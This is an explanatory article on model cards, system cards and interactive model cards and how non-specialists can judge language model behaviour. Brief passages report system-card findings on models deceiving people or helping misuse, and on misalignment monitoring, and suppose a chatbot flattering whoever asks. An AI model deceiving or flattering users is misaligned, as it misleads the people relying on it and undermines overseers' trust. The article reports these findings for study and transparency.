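# Interactive model cards and tools that let non-specialists inspect how language models behave

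## What is a model card, and what does an interactive one add?

A model card is a short structured document that reports what a machine-learning model is for, what data its developers used, how well it performs and where it fails. An interactive model card also lets the reader run the model, give it new examples or data, and regroup the test results. Both are meant to help people who did not build a model find out how it behaves. This is hardest for non-specialists, people without formal training in machine learning, who may use a language model every day but have little besides its answers to judge it by.

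### Models that sort and models that write

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take the phrase "So long and thanks for" as their example. Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33, and spreads the rest over other words. To write, the program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

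A prompt is the text a user types in. A model can answer a question in a prompt because answers tended to follow questions in its training text. Developers strengthen this tendency with instruction tuning, which is further training on hundreds of thousands of questions, answers and other instructions. Models also learn unwanted tendencies from their training text. If the text often refers to professors as "he", the model may link professors with men, even though no developer intended it.

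Developers can also turn a language model into a classifier, which assigns each text one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or an online comment "toxic" or "not toxic". In principle, a classifier is easy to check. People label a set of examples by hand, the model labels the same examples, and a tester counts the disagreements.

A chatbot has no fixed list of outputs. If a user asks one to explain a lease, many different replies might be good, and many others might be bad in different ways. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, list further obstacles. The same prompt can produce different replies because they are generated partly at random. Providers update their models, often without publishing the details. Even a model's creators cannot fully predict how it will respond to some inputs. Besides the model,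 the product that people use usually includes a system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. It may also include filters or a search engine, and any of these parts can change the chatbot's behaviour.

### The 2019 proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They objected that developers released models with very little documentation, so the people a model failed were often the first to discover the fault. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers of those systems had no document where they could look up these errors.

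As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each released model come with a model card, a record of one or two pages similar to the datasheet for an electronic component. They intended the cards for machine-learning practitioners, software developers, policymakers and "impacted individuals", who might use a card to seek redress, among others. They proposed nine sections and filled them in for two real models, including one that scores online comments for toxicity, developed by Jigsaw, then a sister company of Google.

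| Section | Entry in the toxicity card, in brief |
|---|---|
| Model details | A neural network from 2017 that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic |
| Intended use | Supporting human moderators and giving feedback to commenters; not fully automated moderation, and not judgments about individuals |
| Factors | Words for groups that often come under attack, by sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
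| Metrics | A measure of how well the model separates toxic from harmless comments for each group |
| Evaluation data | Artificial sentences: templates with one identity word after another in the same slot |
| Training data | Proprietary; includes comments from forums such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, with labels from crowd workers |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each identity word, for version 1 and version 5 of the model |
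| Ethical considerations | The team's stated values; for privacy, the model ignores a user's history |
| Caveats and recommendations | The artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments |

Most of this is ordinary good record-keeping. The quantitative section is distinctive because Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, as well as in total.

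### Counting the mistakes

For a classifier, most of the usual measures come from four counts. Suppose testers run a toxicity classifier on 1,000 comments, 100 of which are toxic in the judgment of human readers. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the comment | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Model lets it pass | 40 | 870 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

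Accuracy, the share of all comments that the model labels correctly, is 93 per cent (60 + 870 = 930 out of 1,000). Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is 67 per cent (60 out of 90). Recall, the share of toxic comments that the model flags, is 60 per cent (60 out of 100).

An accuracy of 93 per cent is only three points better than the 90 per cent a program would score by never flagging anything. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* gives a more extreme example, a disease present in 0.1 per cent of samples. A model that returns "no disease" for every sample is 99.9 per cent accurate but useless, because it misses every case of the disease.

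Which type of error matters more depends on a person's relationship to the system. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people running the system may care most about missed detections and the people being watched about false alarms. Developers can often reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. Many classifiers flag whatever scores above a threshold, so raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more missed detections. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that cards shown on a screen could include a slider, so that readers could move the threshold and watch the figures change. This is a minor suggestion in their paper, but it would make part of the card interactive.

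A slice is a subset of test examples that share a property. Suppose 50 of the same 1,000 comments mention a religion, 10 of them toxic and 40 harmless, and the model flags 8 of the toxic ones and 15 of the harmless ones. Within this slice, accuracy drops to 66 per cent and precision to 35 per cent. The slice contains only 5 per cent of the comments but half of all the false alarms, which the overall figure doesn't show. Results from so few comments are uncertain, which is why Mitchell and colleagues wanted error bars on results for each group.

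Mitchell and colleagues' other example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, shows a real problem that checking age or gender alone would not have located. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, so its precision was low for older men. It also missed more of the genuine smiles among men as a whole, which is a failure of recall. Mitchell and colleagues take the reason for checking combinations from a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. As the judges pointed out, the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but the women were white and the Black workers were men.

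The toxicity card showed a similar gap in version 1 of the model, which did badly on comments containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". Version 5 performed more evenly.

All of this depends on the card's author. A developer can report results only for groups that someone has labelled in the test data. The smile card has no figures for skin type because the photographs carried no such labels, a gap listed among its caveats. A developer can also choose a flattering test. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They wanted technical and non-technical people to supplement it with outside audits and hostile testing.

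### Reading, trying, asking and viewing

Readers of a static model card get answers only to the questions its author thought of, in the author's vocabulary. Google's introduction to the format, *Model Cards*, describes today's cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences". An interactive card lets readers ask their own questions. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype for a classifier of positive and negative sentences, in which readers could type in a sentence, upload data or define their own slice of the data. The card keeps its static sections, and readers can use these tools to check them.

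A person can inspect a model in four broad ways. They can run it, read about it, ask about it, or view some display of its internal state. For example, a tenant using a housing advice service's website might wonder how far to rely on its chatbot.

The tenant might start with the chatbot's model card, or with its system card, a longer document in which an AI company describes a deployed system and its safety tests. From either, the tenant may learn that the developers tested the chatbot only in English and do not intend it for questions about court deadlines. This is useful information that the tenant could hardly have found alone, but the card covers only what the developers tested and chose to publish.

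Trying the chatbot gets around that limit. The tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit over a stained carpet, then sends the question again with "I am the landlord" in place of "I am the tenant". This is a counterfactual edit, which changes one part of an input to see whether the output changes. If the advice changes to favour whoever is asking, the tenant has learned something that may not appear on any card. But two replies are a very small sample, and some of the difference could come from randomness in how the chatbot generates replies.

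The tenant could instead ask the chatbot directly, "Do you tend to side with the person you are talking to?" It will reply immediately and in plain language. But it produces this reply the same way as any other, by predicting likely words, so an admission or denial that sounds frank still needs checking against what the chatbot does. A separate system that answers questions from the chatbot's test records would avoid this weakness but have the same gaps as those records.

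Viewing requires extra software. Suppose the website shows a gauge labeled "flattery" beside the conversation, and the gauge rises and falls from one reply to the next. The software calculates the reading from the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes text. The tenant can read the gauge without knowing how to write test questions, but can't tell by looking at it whether it actually measures flattery.

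### What counts as understanding

Liao and Vaughan separate functional understanding, which concerns what a model can do, from mechanistic understanding, which concerns how it works inside. The tenant mostly needs functional understanding, in the form of a sound mental model, which is an idea of how the chatbot behaves that is good enough to predict what it will do. Even within functional understanding, people use the word "understanding" for different things. It can mean being able to state what the chatbot is for, predict its behaviour on new questions, or tell when to distrust it, or it can mean simply feeling that the chatbot makes sense.

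Researchers who run experiments distinguish between objective understanding, how well a person predicts a model's behaviour or answers factual questions about it, and self-reported understanding, how well the person says they understand it. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured both for an algorithm that decides university admissions. They defined understanding as the ability to see which attributes cause the algorithm's decision and to predict how a change in the situation would alter it, and tested this with a twelve-question quiz. To measure self-reported understanding, they asked participants to rate their agreement with a single statement, "I understand the admission algorithm", on a seven-point scale.

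A person can feel they understand a chatbot without being able to predict what it will say. The tenant may be able to recite the chatbot's purpose from the card but not know how it will answer a question about the carpet. Long use may have taught the tenant to double-check anything about deadlines, without knowing which wrong date to expect. Fluent, courteous replies can make a person feel well acquainted with a chatbot, though they are evidence only that it writes well. Conversely, someone who has seen how complicated a model is might predict it well and still hesitate to claim to understand it.

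Prediction is the most demanding of these tests because a person must give a definite answer about a case they have not seen, which can then be checked against the model's actual output. By comparison, a person can copy a statement of purpose from the card, a reported feeling cannot be marked wrong, and knowing when to distrust a model takes only a rough idea of where it makes errors. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a version of prediction called forward simulation, in which people receive an input and an explanation and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. Including incorrect outputs matters because someone who knows housing law and assumes that the chatbot knows it too will predict perfectly as long as the chatbot is right, so only its mistakes show whether that person understands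 the chatbot or just the law.

A harder variant is counterfactual simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it as asking people what would have to change in an input to get a different result. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adopts a later form, in which people see the original input, the output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered input. The tenant faces this second task when they have seen one reply about the carpet and wonder what reply the landlord would have got.

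A prediction score can mislead for much the same reason that accuracy can. If a chatbot answers nine questions in ten correctly, a person who always guesses "it will get this one right" scores 90 per cent without learning anything about when it fails. People can also predict correctly from common sense alone. Most would guess that better grades help an applicant, whether or not they had learned anything about the algorithm, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some of the applicants' attributes. With chatbots, the same prompt can also produce different replies, so no one can be expected to predict the exact words. A fair question has to be about a tendency, such as how often in twenty attempts the chatbot will take the landlord's side.

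## What do published model cards tell readers without technical training?

A tenant who wanted to read about the housing chatbot would first have to find out which model it runs on. If the model came from one of the large AI companies, its system card might be more than 200 pages long. If the housing service had downloaded a free model from a sharing site, the model card would probably be much shorter, perhaps with nothing on bias or risk.

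### The large companies' cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two versions of the same model. Fable is the version for general use, with extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The card opens with an executive summary, but the whole document is over 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The June card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, whose reviewer had worked through several similar cards before and still admits to skipping parts. The later review suggests that confused readers ask a chatbot, such as Fable itself.

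Anthropic also publishes shorter pages, such as *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, its launch post for the June models. The post has one short paragraph on misaligned behaviour, which includes deceiving people and helping users to misuse the model. Anthropic's automated tests found that the level of such behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model. The post adds a chart and refers readers to section 6.2.3.1 of the system card for more. Readers who don't know how Opus 4.8 behaves can't tell from this how often the new model deceives anyone.

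The product page for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a table comparing five models from three companies. On one coding test, for example, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent. All the rows concern capability, and Anthropic refers readers to the system card for safety results. Even the capability scores are easy to misread. In one cybersecurity row, the Fable 5.2 column shows 76.3 per cent and the GPT-6 Astra column 61 per cent, but small labels show that the first score belongs to Mythos 5.2 and the second to GPT-6 Cyber. The two companies' scores also come from different tasks, according to a footnote. A reader who missed the labels and the footnote would think the row compared Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on the same test.

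OpenAI posts its system cards on a dedicated website, *Deployment safety*. In November 2026 the site included cards for an image generator and a cybersecurity model, as well as updates to older cards. OpenAI documented one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, so readers interested in Terra need both documents. Cards also change after publication. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

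For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also published a shorter *Safety overview* in numbered points. It is quicker to read than a full card but not always easier to understand. The point about monitoring repeats a paragraph from OpenAI's full card word for word, including the phrase "misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference", meaning that OpenAI checks for unwanted behaviour whenever customers have the model use tools. Another point is that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. This is an improvement, but readers would also need the number of flags to judge whether such behaviour is rare.

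In its card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes with reasoning effort, meaning how much thinking a model does on a problem. The curves give a fuller picture, but readers can use them only if they know which setting their own chatbot runs at. OpenAI also warns that the card's figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A reader comparing two cards could find different scores for what looks like the same model.

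Google writes its model cards mainly for developers but says they can also give useful insights to companies, regulators and end users. It sometimes publishes a card inside a longer technical report.

Readers can use these documents to compare models, within the limits above, but can do little else. Anthropic's system cards and the PDF of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are fixed documents. A reader can search them for a word but cannot add a test example or regroup the results by subsets of the test data. Anyone who wants to try the model has to open the chatbot separately, and what they find there does not change the published figures.

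The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require developers to publish some information about their models, but not to let readers test them. Under the EU law, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. They must also give fuller technical documentation to regulators on request, and some information to businesses that build on the model, but they need not publish either. The California law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. When they release a new one, they must publish a report, which can be a system card, that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks.

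### Cards on model-sharing sites

Most models come from outside these companies. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted over 1.6 million of them in April 2025. Anyone can upload a model there, and the uploader is responsible for writing its card.

That month Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, in *AI Model Cards*, reviewed 90 cards from four sites: 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle, and 10 each from Nvidia's and Google's catalogues. They chose cards for the most downloaded, most liked or trending models, read each one in full and recorded the kinds of information it contained.

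| Information | Cards that include it, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Basic details of the model | 85 |
| Intended use | 69 |
| Training data | 39 |
| Known limitations | 38 |
| Evaluation and performance | 36 |
| Risks, including misuse | 34 |
| Possible bias | 22 |
| Measures to reduce bias | 5 |
| Measures to reduce risks | 4 |

These counts probably make model cards in general look more informative than they are, since developers have more reason to document a popular model than an obscure one. They also include cards that mention a topic but explain little about it. Many of the 69 entries on intended use, for example, explained more about how to run the model than about what it was for. Five of the cards, all from Hugging Face, were mostly empty.

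Comparing cards is also difficult because developers use different headings. Test results appeared under "Evaluation results", "Performance" or "Benchmarks", and no card used the original heading, "Quantitative analyses". Google, where the format originated, included less information in its seven cards for Gemini models than in its three for Gemma, another family of its models. Nvidia's cards were the most thorough, with separate entries on privacy, safety and risk.

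Mehraj and colleagues' sample is small, but a larger study of Hugging Face cards found a similar pattern. Developers tended to fill in the training details and neglect evaluation and environmental impact, according to Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, who summarise the study in a 2025 paper.

When a card doesn't answer a question, users can post it on the model's discussion page. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, collected discussions from Hugging Face in January 2024. They used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to pick out those that contained a question, and checked it against human judgment on a sample of 331, where it was right 94 per cent of the time. This left 11,278 discussions. About 43 per cent received a reply within a day, and 31 per cent never received one. (The abstract has a figure of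 40.1 per cent without a response, but this is a share of the discussions still open.)

Toma and colleagues then took a random sample of 419 questions and checked whether the standard model card template had a place for each answer. It did for 178 questions, or 42.5 per cent. Half of these were about basic model details, such as how the developers trained the model or whether its licence allowed commercial use. For 22 questions, the answer was already in the card and the user had either missed it or not looked. Of the questions with no place in the template, 82 were about how to use the model, 41 about particular errors, 36 about future versions and 19 about the memory or hardware the model needed.

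None of the 419 questions belonged under ethical considerations, and only one was about results for combinations of groups, a central part of Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. The people who post on these pages are mostly trying to get a model running on their own machines, so their questions don't show whether other people want this information. Someone turned down for a flat by software built on the same model would probably not know the page existed. Toma and colleagues recommend more detail on a model's architecture and training code, and new sections on usage and hardware. These changes would help the people who post questions, but not the rejected applicant.

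### How readers respond to model cards

Technical language is an obstacle for these readers. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) offer a plainer description of a model for people who work on policy. They concede that it would not be enough for researchers, but argue that it gives policy readers the baseline they need to ask follow-up questions. They also argue that plain wording can't make up for missing facts. Using the example of LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train AI models, they say that a card with too little information about where the training data came from can hide a safety risk that matters more to policymakers than to the card's usual readers.

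For its *User Studies* in 2022, Hugging Face showed eight people an ordinary static model card, an interactive one and a semi-interactive one. Only some of the eight could count as non-specialists. They were two machine-learning engineers, a developer advocate, a lawyer working on technology and regulation, a policy manager who was also an AI researcher, a monetisation lead, an executive assistant and a research intern. They found the static card concise, complete and readable. A few really liked the interactive card, but most found it overwhelming, and several suggested adding it to a basic card as an extra for more advanced readers. The semi-interactive card also overwhelmed several people, though less so.

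These results come from only eight people, so they suggest but don't establish that extra features can put readers off. But some analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study could not tell from a plain static card what the model was for.

Hugging Face's respondents also ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second in the order they read a card, and found it the hardest to write. That difficulty may help explain why Mehraj and colleagues so often found nothing on these subjects. Hugging Face built a tool that suggests text for the section based on the type of model, or default text if the author doesn't specify a type. The tool encourages people to write something, but an author who accepts the suggestion unchanged will publish a general warning about that type of model, with no information about how this particular one fails.

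*Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled comparison that gives stronger evidence about length. Non-experts received either the full model card of an existing AI system or a shorter version, and answered questions about the system. People with the full card could use it to answer the questions, but they were less confident in their answers and rated the card as less understandable than people with a shorter version did. So a designer who relied on readers' ratings would keep shortening the card, even where the longer text had given people the information they needed to answer.

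However, the short version made people consider the AI somewhat less trustworthy. They may have suspected that a brief card was leaving something out, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since a reader may be right to distrust a system with little documentation. In all versions, participants had a positive attitude towards looking for information about the AI. The questions tested whether people could find and use the card's information, but not whether they could predict what the system would do.

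### A card for the public

A shortened model card is still a document planned for engineers. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a card designed for a wider audience from the start. The card summarises an impact assessment report, a long document that sets out the benefits and risks of using an AI system for a particular purpose.

The study began with three focus groups totaling 12 people: five AI developers, three compliance experts and four people with neither role. Participants wanted to know what data a system collects about them, how risky it is, who certified it and whom to contact when something goes wrong. A typical model card has little information about whom to contact, although Mitchell and colleagues hoped the cards would help people seek redress.

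The finished card fits on a single sheet. The top shows the system's purpose and a coloured bar for its risk level under the EU's AI Act. The section below covers its benefits, its risks with the measures against them, and the data and models it uses, laid out as grids in which filled boxes show, for example, which people each risk affects. The bottom has contact details for reporting problems and a code that a phone can scan to open the full report. The phrases are short, and the team calculated that a reader of 16 or 17 could follow the text. They dropped the icons for types of data because a system that collects many types could fill a small card with clutter.

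The team then tested the card on 235 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online service that finds research participants. The group included 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public selected to match the US population by age, sex and race. The members of the public rated their own knowledge of AI at 2.96 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.82 for the developers, so they were not all complete beginners.

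Each participant completed two tasks, one with the card and one with a full report. One task concerned an invented supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces, and the other an invented car park camera that reads number plates. After reading, the participant wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. The developers and compliance experts chose whether to advise an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation running the system and chose whether to thank it or ask it to remove the system.

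Two of the paper's authors scored every email from 1 to 5. They knew which group the writer belonged to, but not whether the writer had used the card or the report. A vague email that could have been about any AI system scored 1. To score 5, an email had to be specific to the system, make a clear recommendation and support it with varied arguments about topics such as risks, data and benefits. Participants rated usability themselves on a standard questionnaire scored out of 100.

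| Average result, report → card | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality (out of 5) | 2.17 → 3.53 | 2.31 → 3.59 | 1.91 → 2.92 |
| Arguments per email | 2.61 → 3.53 | 2.95 → 3.26 | 1.57 → 2.34 |
| Time to read and write | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s |
| Usability (out of 100) | 59 → 67 | 58 → 69 | 49 → 63 |
| Share who preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

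Quality improved by a large margin, at least one point on a five-point scale in every group. With the card, members of the public wrote better emails on average than developers or compliance experts did with the report, although the groups had slightly different tasks. Participants' self-rated expertise made no significant difference to the scores. The time savings were more modest, averaging between one and two and a half minutes, and times varied by more than that within each group.

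Some of the improvement may come from how the team measured quality. The scoring rewarded emails that mentioned risks and the measures against them, which the card lists side by side. The report contained the same kinds of information in longer prose, where it was harder to find. Making it easier to find is valuable and was the team's aim, but someone could copy three risks from the card into a good email without understanding the system well, and the experiment had no quiz or prediction task to test that understanding. The team also designed the card, wrote the report used for comparison and scored the results, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

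Participants' comments help explain why a large minority preferred the report. One developer thought the card "a little simple" and suspected that something was missing from the big picture, which is consistent with the lower trust in Bracamonte and colleagues' short version. Others wanted the detail because they had to justify a recommendation. The grids also confused at least one member of the public, who complained that a filled box was no use without an explanation. But one reader of the report felt that it required higher education. Bogucka and colleagues suggest using the card together with full reports, not as a replacement for them.

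Clearer presentation can help readers understand numbers too. Bogucka and colleagues cite research that people who struggle with figures understand a risk better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". They also describe an experiment in which non-experts better understood a table of a classifier's right and wrong answers after researchers put its terms in context and added a flow chart for reading it. Developers could make both changes to existing model cards without new tests.

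A static card of this kind works best for a system with one job. A face-recognition checkout does the same thing for every customer, so an author can list in advance what data it takes, whom it might harm and how. Bogucka and colleagues also drew up an example card for a system that helps allocate housing benefit, which also has a defined task. A similar card for the tenant's chatbot could explain who runs it, whether it stores conversations and where to complain. It could also give a general warning that the chatbot tends to agree with users. But the chatbot's advice about a stained carpet may change when the landlord asks, depending on how that particular conversation is worded, and no author can list every possible conversation in advance.

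## How does an interactive model card work, and what did its users learn from it?

An interactive model card lets readers add cases that its author left out. Crisan and colleagues introduced the format in 2022. They interviewed ten experts about a mock-up, built a prototype for one small model, and watched twenty analysts use the prototype. Most of the analysts found it easier to understand than an ordinary model card, though much of the improvement probably came from clearer writing and layout.

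### Using the prototype

The prototype describes a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a sentence positive or negative. The model's developers further trained DistilBERT, a compact version of a general-purpose language model, on SST-2, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews. The classifier already had a card on Hugging Face, with the usual text and a box for trying out a single sentence. Crisan and colleagues used this as the standard card in their study and reworked its contents for the interactive one.

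Suppose a manager at the housing advice service opens the interactive card to check whether this classifier could find complaints in tenants' feedback. The card has a plain-language overview with a short bulleted list of essentials, which the manager can expand to see technical details. Colour and highlighting draw attention to the model's task and its two possible outputs.

A separate performance area has a chart of accuracy, precision and recall on the training and test data, whereas the standard card had only accuracy. The chart also shows results for subsets of sentences that mention groups protected under US law, such as those defined by race, gender or veteran status.

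The manager can then add their own tests. They can define a new slice of the model's data, such as every sentence containing "not", to see whether negation causes extra errors. They can also upload a dataset, such as 300 old feedback forms that staff have already sorted into complaints and praise, or type in a sentence, such as "The repair was quick but the damp came back." The charts update immediately to include the new results.

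After typing in a sentence, the manager sees the model's prediction and can agree or disagree with it. If the model labels the sentence about damp as positive and the manager disagrees, the card records the correct label as negative and adds the sentence to the chart as one of the model's errors. This changes the score but not the model, which will make the same mistake next time. Being able to disagree is useful when a reader's idea of a complaint differs from that of the people who labelled the film reviews. But the score for a reader's own sentences also depends on which ones they choose, so a manager who types in only tricky sentences will get a low score that is a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary feedback.

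For readers who don't know what to type, the card offers sentence templates, including some that express mixed feelings and some that mention sensitive characteristics. It also includes definitions, short explanations of how to read the charts, and warnings, for example about the age of the training data. Another panel compares the reader's data with the model's. The mock-up for the experts showed this comparison as a scatter plot with a dot for each sentence. If the feedback forms clustered far from the film reviews, the manager would have reason to doubt that the published accuracy applied to the forms.

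### Where the slices come from

The ready-made slices come from a toolkit that Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) describe in *Robustness Gym*. Jesse Vig and Nazneen Rajani worked on both the toolkit and the card. One reason for the toolkit was the lack of published test results. In September 2020, only 6 per cent of the 3,301 models on Hugging Face had a card with any information about evaluation.

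Goel and colleagues use "slice" broadly, for any collection of examples that someone tests separately. Their toolkit can produce slices in four ways.

| Method | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Selects existing examples that share a property | Film reviews of fewer than 50 words |
| Transformation | Alters examples to see whether the model responds correctly | Replacing words with synonyms |
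| Attack | Alters examples to exploit a weakness | Adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review |
| Evaluation set | Uses another dataset or writes new examples | New reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist |

The interactive card's slices for protected groups are subpopulations, or subsets of the test sentences. To build one, the toolkit first processes every test sentence and stores details such as which words are nouns. It then uses a rule to select sentences. For sentences with female pronouns, the rule can be a list of two words, "her" and "she". The model has already labelled all the test sentences, so the toolkit only has to count the right and wrong answers in the subset, which takes little computing power.

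Word lists are a rough way to find sentences about a group. A list of "her" and "she" would miss "My grandmother loved it", and a list for race that included "black" would pick up reviews of black comedies. A reader would need to know which words define a slice labelled "gender" before relying on a good score for it.

Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit on a commercial sentiment classifier at Salesforce, in a three-hour video session with a member of the team that built the classifier. One of the researchers operated the software throughout. The team was most interested in possible bias affecting identity groups, so they first tested slices for nine identity words, and found no drop in performance. Performance then fell by up to 18 per cent on slices for particular topics, by 6 per cent when they simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5 per cent on an outside dataset.

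This case suggests a weakness in the interactive card's defaults, which focus on protected groups. If a card for the Salesforce model had used similar defaults, a reader might have seen reassuring scores on every ready-made slice. To find the problem with topics, they would have had to think of creating a topic slice themselves.

### Why small slices need a warning

Suppose a model correctly labels 18 of the 20 sentences in one slice and 900 of the 1,000 in another. It scores 90 per cent on both, but the first score is much less certain. With a different 20 sentences, the model could easily have got 16 right, or all 20.

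A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If testers drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the model's true accuracy. The simplest formula works badly for small slices. For 18 out of 20, it produces a range of 77 to 103 per cent, although no model can be right more than 100 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. Its two ends are:

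(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score as a fraction, n is the number of sentences, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

| Correct answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |

With 20 test sentences, the model's true error rate might be anywhere from near zero to 30%. Two more errors would lower its score by ten points, but the new range would still overlap with most of the old one.

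A reader who looks only at the scores can easily miss how few examples some of them are based on. One expert whom Crisan and colleagues interviewed thought at first that the model did well for a particular group, then noticed how few examples there were and changed their mind. The prototype displays a warning whenever a slice of the data falls below a set size. Non-specialists may find this warning easier to understand than an interval around the score, but a slice just above the limit gets no warning, even though its score may be almost as uncertain as one just below it.

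When testers check many slices, some will also look bad by chance. The Salesforce session covered 172 slices, and Goel and colleagues found marked drops on 12. If each slice had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about nine would look bad even for a model with no weak spots. How many of the 12 drops would recur in a second test depends largely on how many sentences each slice contained. An interactive card makes it easy to try one slice after another, so its readers face the same risk, most of them without knowing it.

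### What the experts wanted

Six of the ten experts specialised in ethics, two in language processing, one in auditing and one in model development. In hour-long interviews, they thought aloud while exploring the standard card, a Robustness Gym report and the mock-up of an interactive card, which Crisan and colleagues had made from slides. All ten doubted that an analyst without training would understand the model card or know how to act on it.

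Six experts criticised the technical language in all three formats. Three pointed out that terms such as "precision" and "recall" can be difficult even for students of the subject. Four wanted a simple statement of the model's purpose. Many objected to the standard card's description of the model's training data as "fairly neutral", and one asked what that meant. Eight thought the layout of the mock-up helped them focus, though one of these found it cluttered.

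From these interviews, Crisan and colleagues drew four guidelines and applied them in the prototype.

| Guideline | Features of the prototype |
|---|---|
| Plan the order, wording and visual emphasis of information carefully | Bulleted overview with expandable details; less jargon |
| Use interaction to help people form an accurate idea of the model | Custom slices; readers' own sentences and datasets |
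| Explain how to interpret and act on important information | Definitions, notes on the charts, warnings |
| Choose defaults that encourage productive skepticism | Ready-made slices for protected groups |

Productive skepticism means neither trusting a model too much nor dismissing it too readily. It is partly a remedy for anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression despite later evidence. For example, a reader who first sees a high accuracy score may stop looking for faults. Crisan and colleagues wanted the card to prompt readers to keep questioning the model and to make it easy to do so. They also argued that questioning the model would give readers a more intuitive understanding of its intended and unintended uses than simply reading them on a card.

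Some of the analysts in the second study reacted as the researchers had hoped. One liked being able to test the model instead of taking its developer's word. But the same analyst said the card gave "more assurance that this is the right model or not", which could reflect either well-founded confidence or too much trust. The study did not measure whether readers became more doubtful about the model's wrong answers in particular, so its results can't settle which it was.

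One of the experts, a senior researcher in language processing, considered standardisation essential to model cards and argued that interaction makes them more subjective. Everyone who opens a static card sees the same figures, but two people using an interactive card may add different sentences, define different slices and reach opposite opinions of the model. The researcher wanted the interactive material to look clearly different from the rest.

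In response, Crisan and colleagues put the overview and the interactive tools in separate areas of the prototype. This only partly solves the problem, because the charts combine the official test results with results from the reader's own data. But static cards also involve subjective choices, since the developer decides which groups to report, and an interactive card lets someone else check those choices. Readers who want to cite their own results could keep them comparable by stating exactly which sentences and slices they used.

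### What the analysts said

For the second study, Crisan and colleagues recruited analysts through a commercial service that finds research participants. Of the 176 respondents, they excluded 28 with university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science, and 89 who had never used machine-learning or language-processing models. From the remaining 59, they chose ten who rarely or never wrote code and ten who wrote code daily or weekly.

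These twenty "non-expert analysts" included a finance director and a project manager, but also two data scientists, a machine-learning researcher and a machine-learning developer. The study lists eleven as advanced or expert in machine learning or data science, and ten as familiar with sentiment analysis. Everyone in the group had used such a model before, so the results may not apply to the general public.

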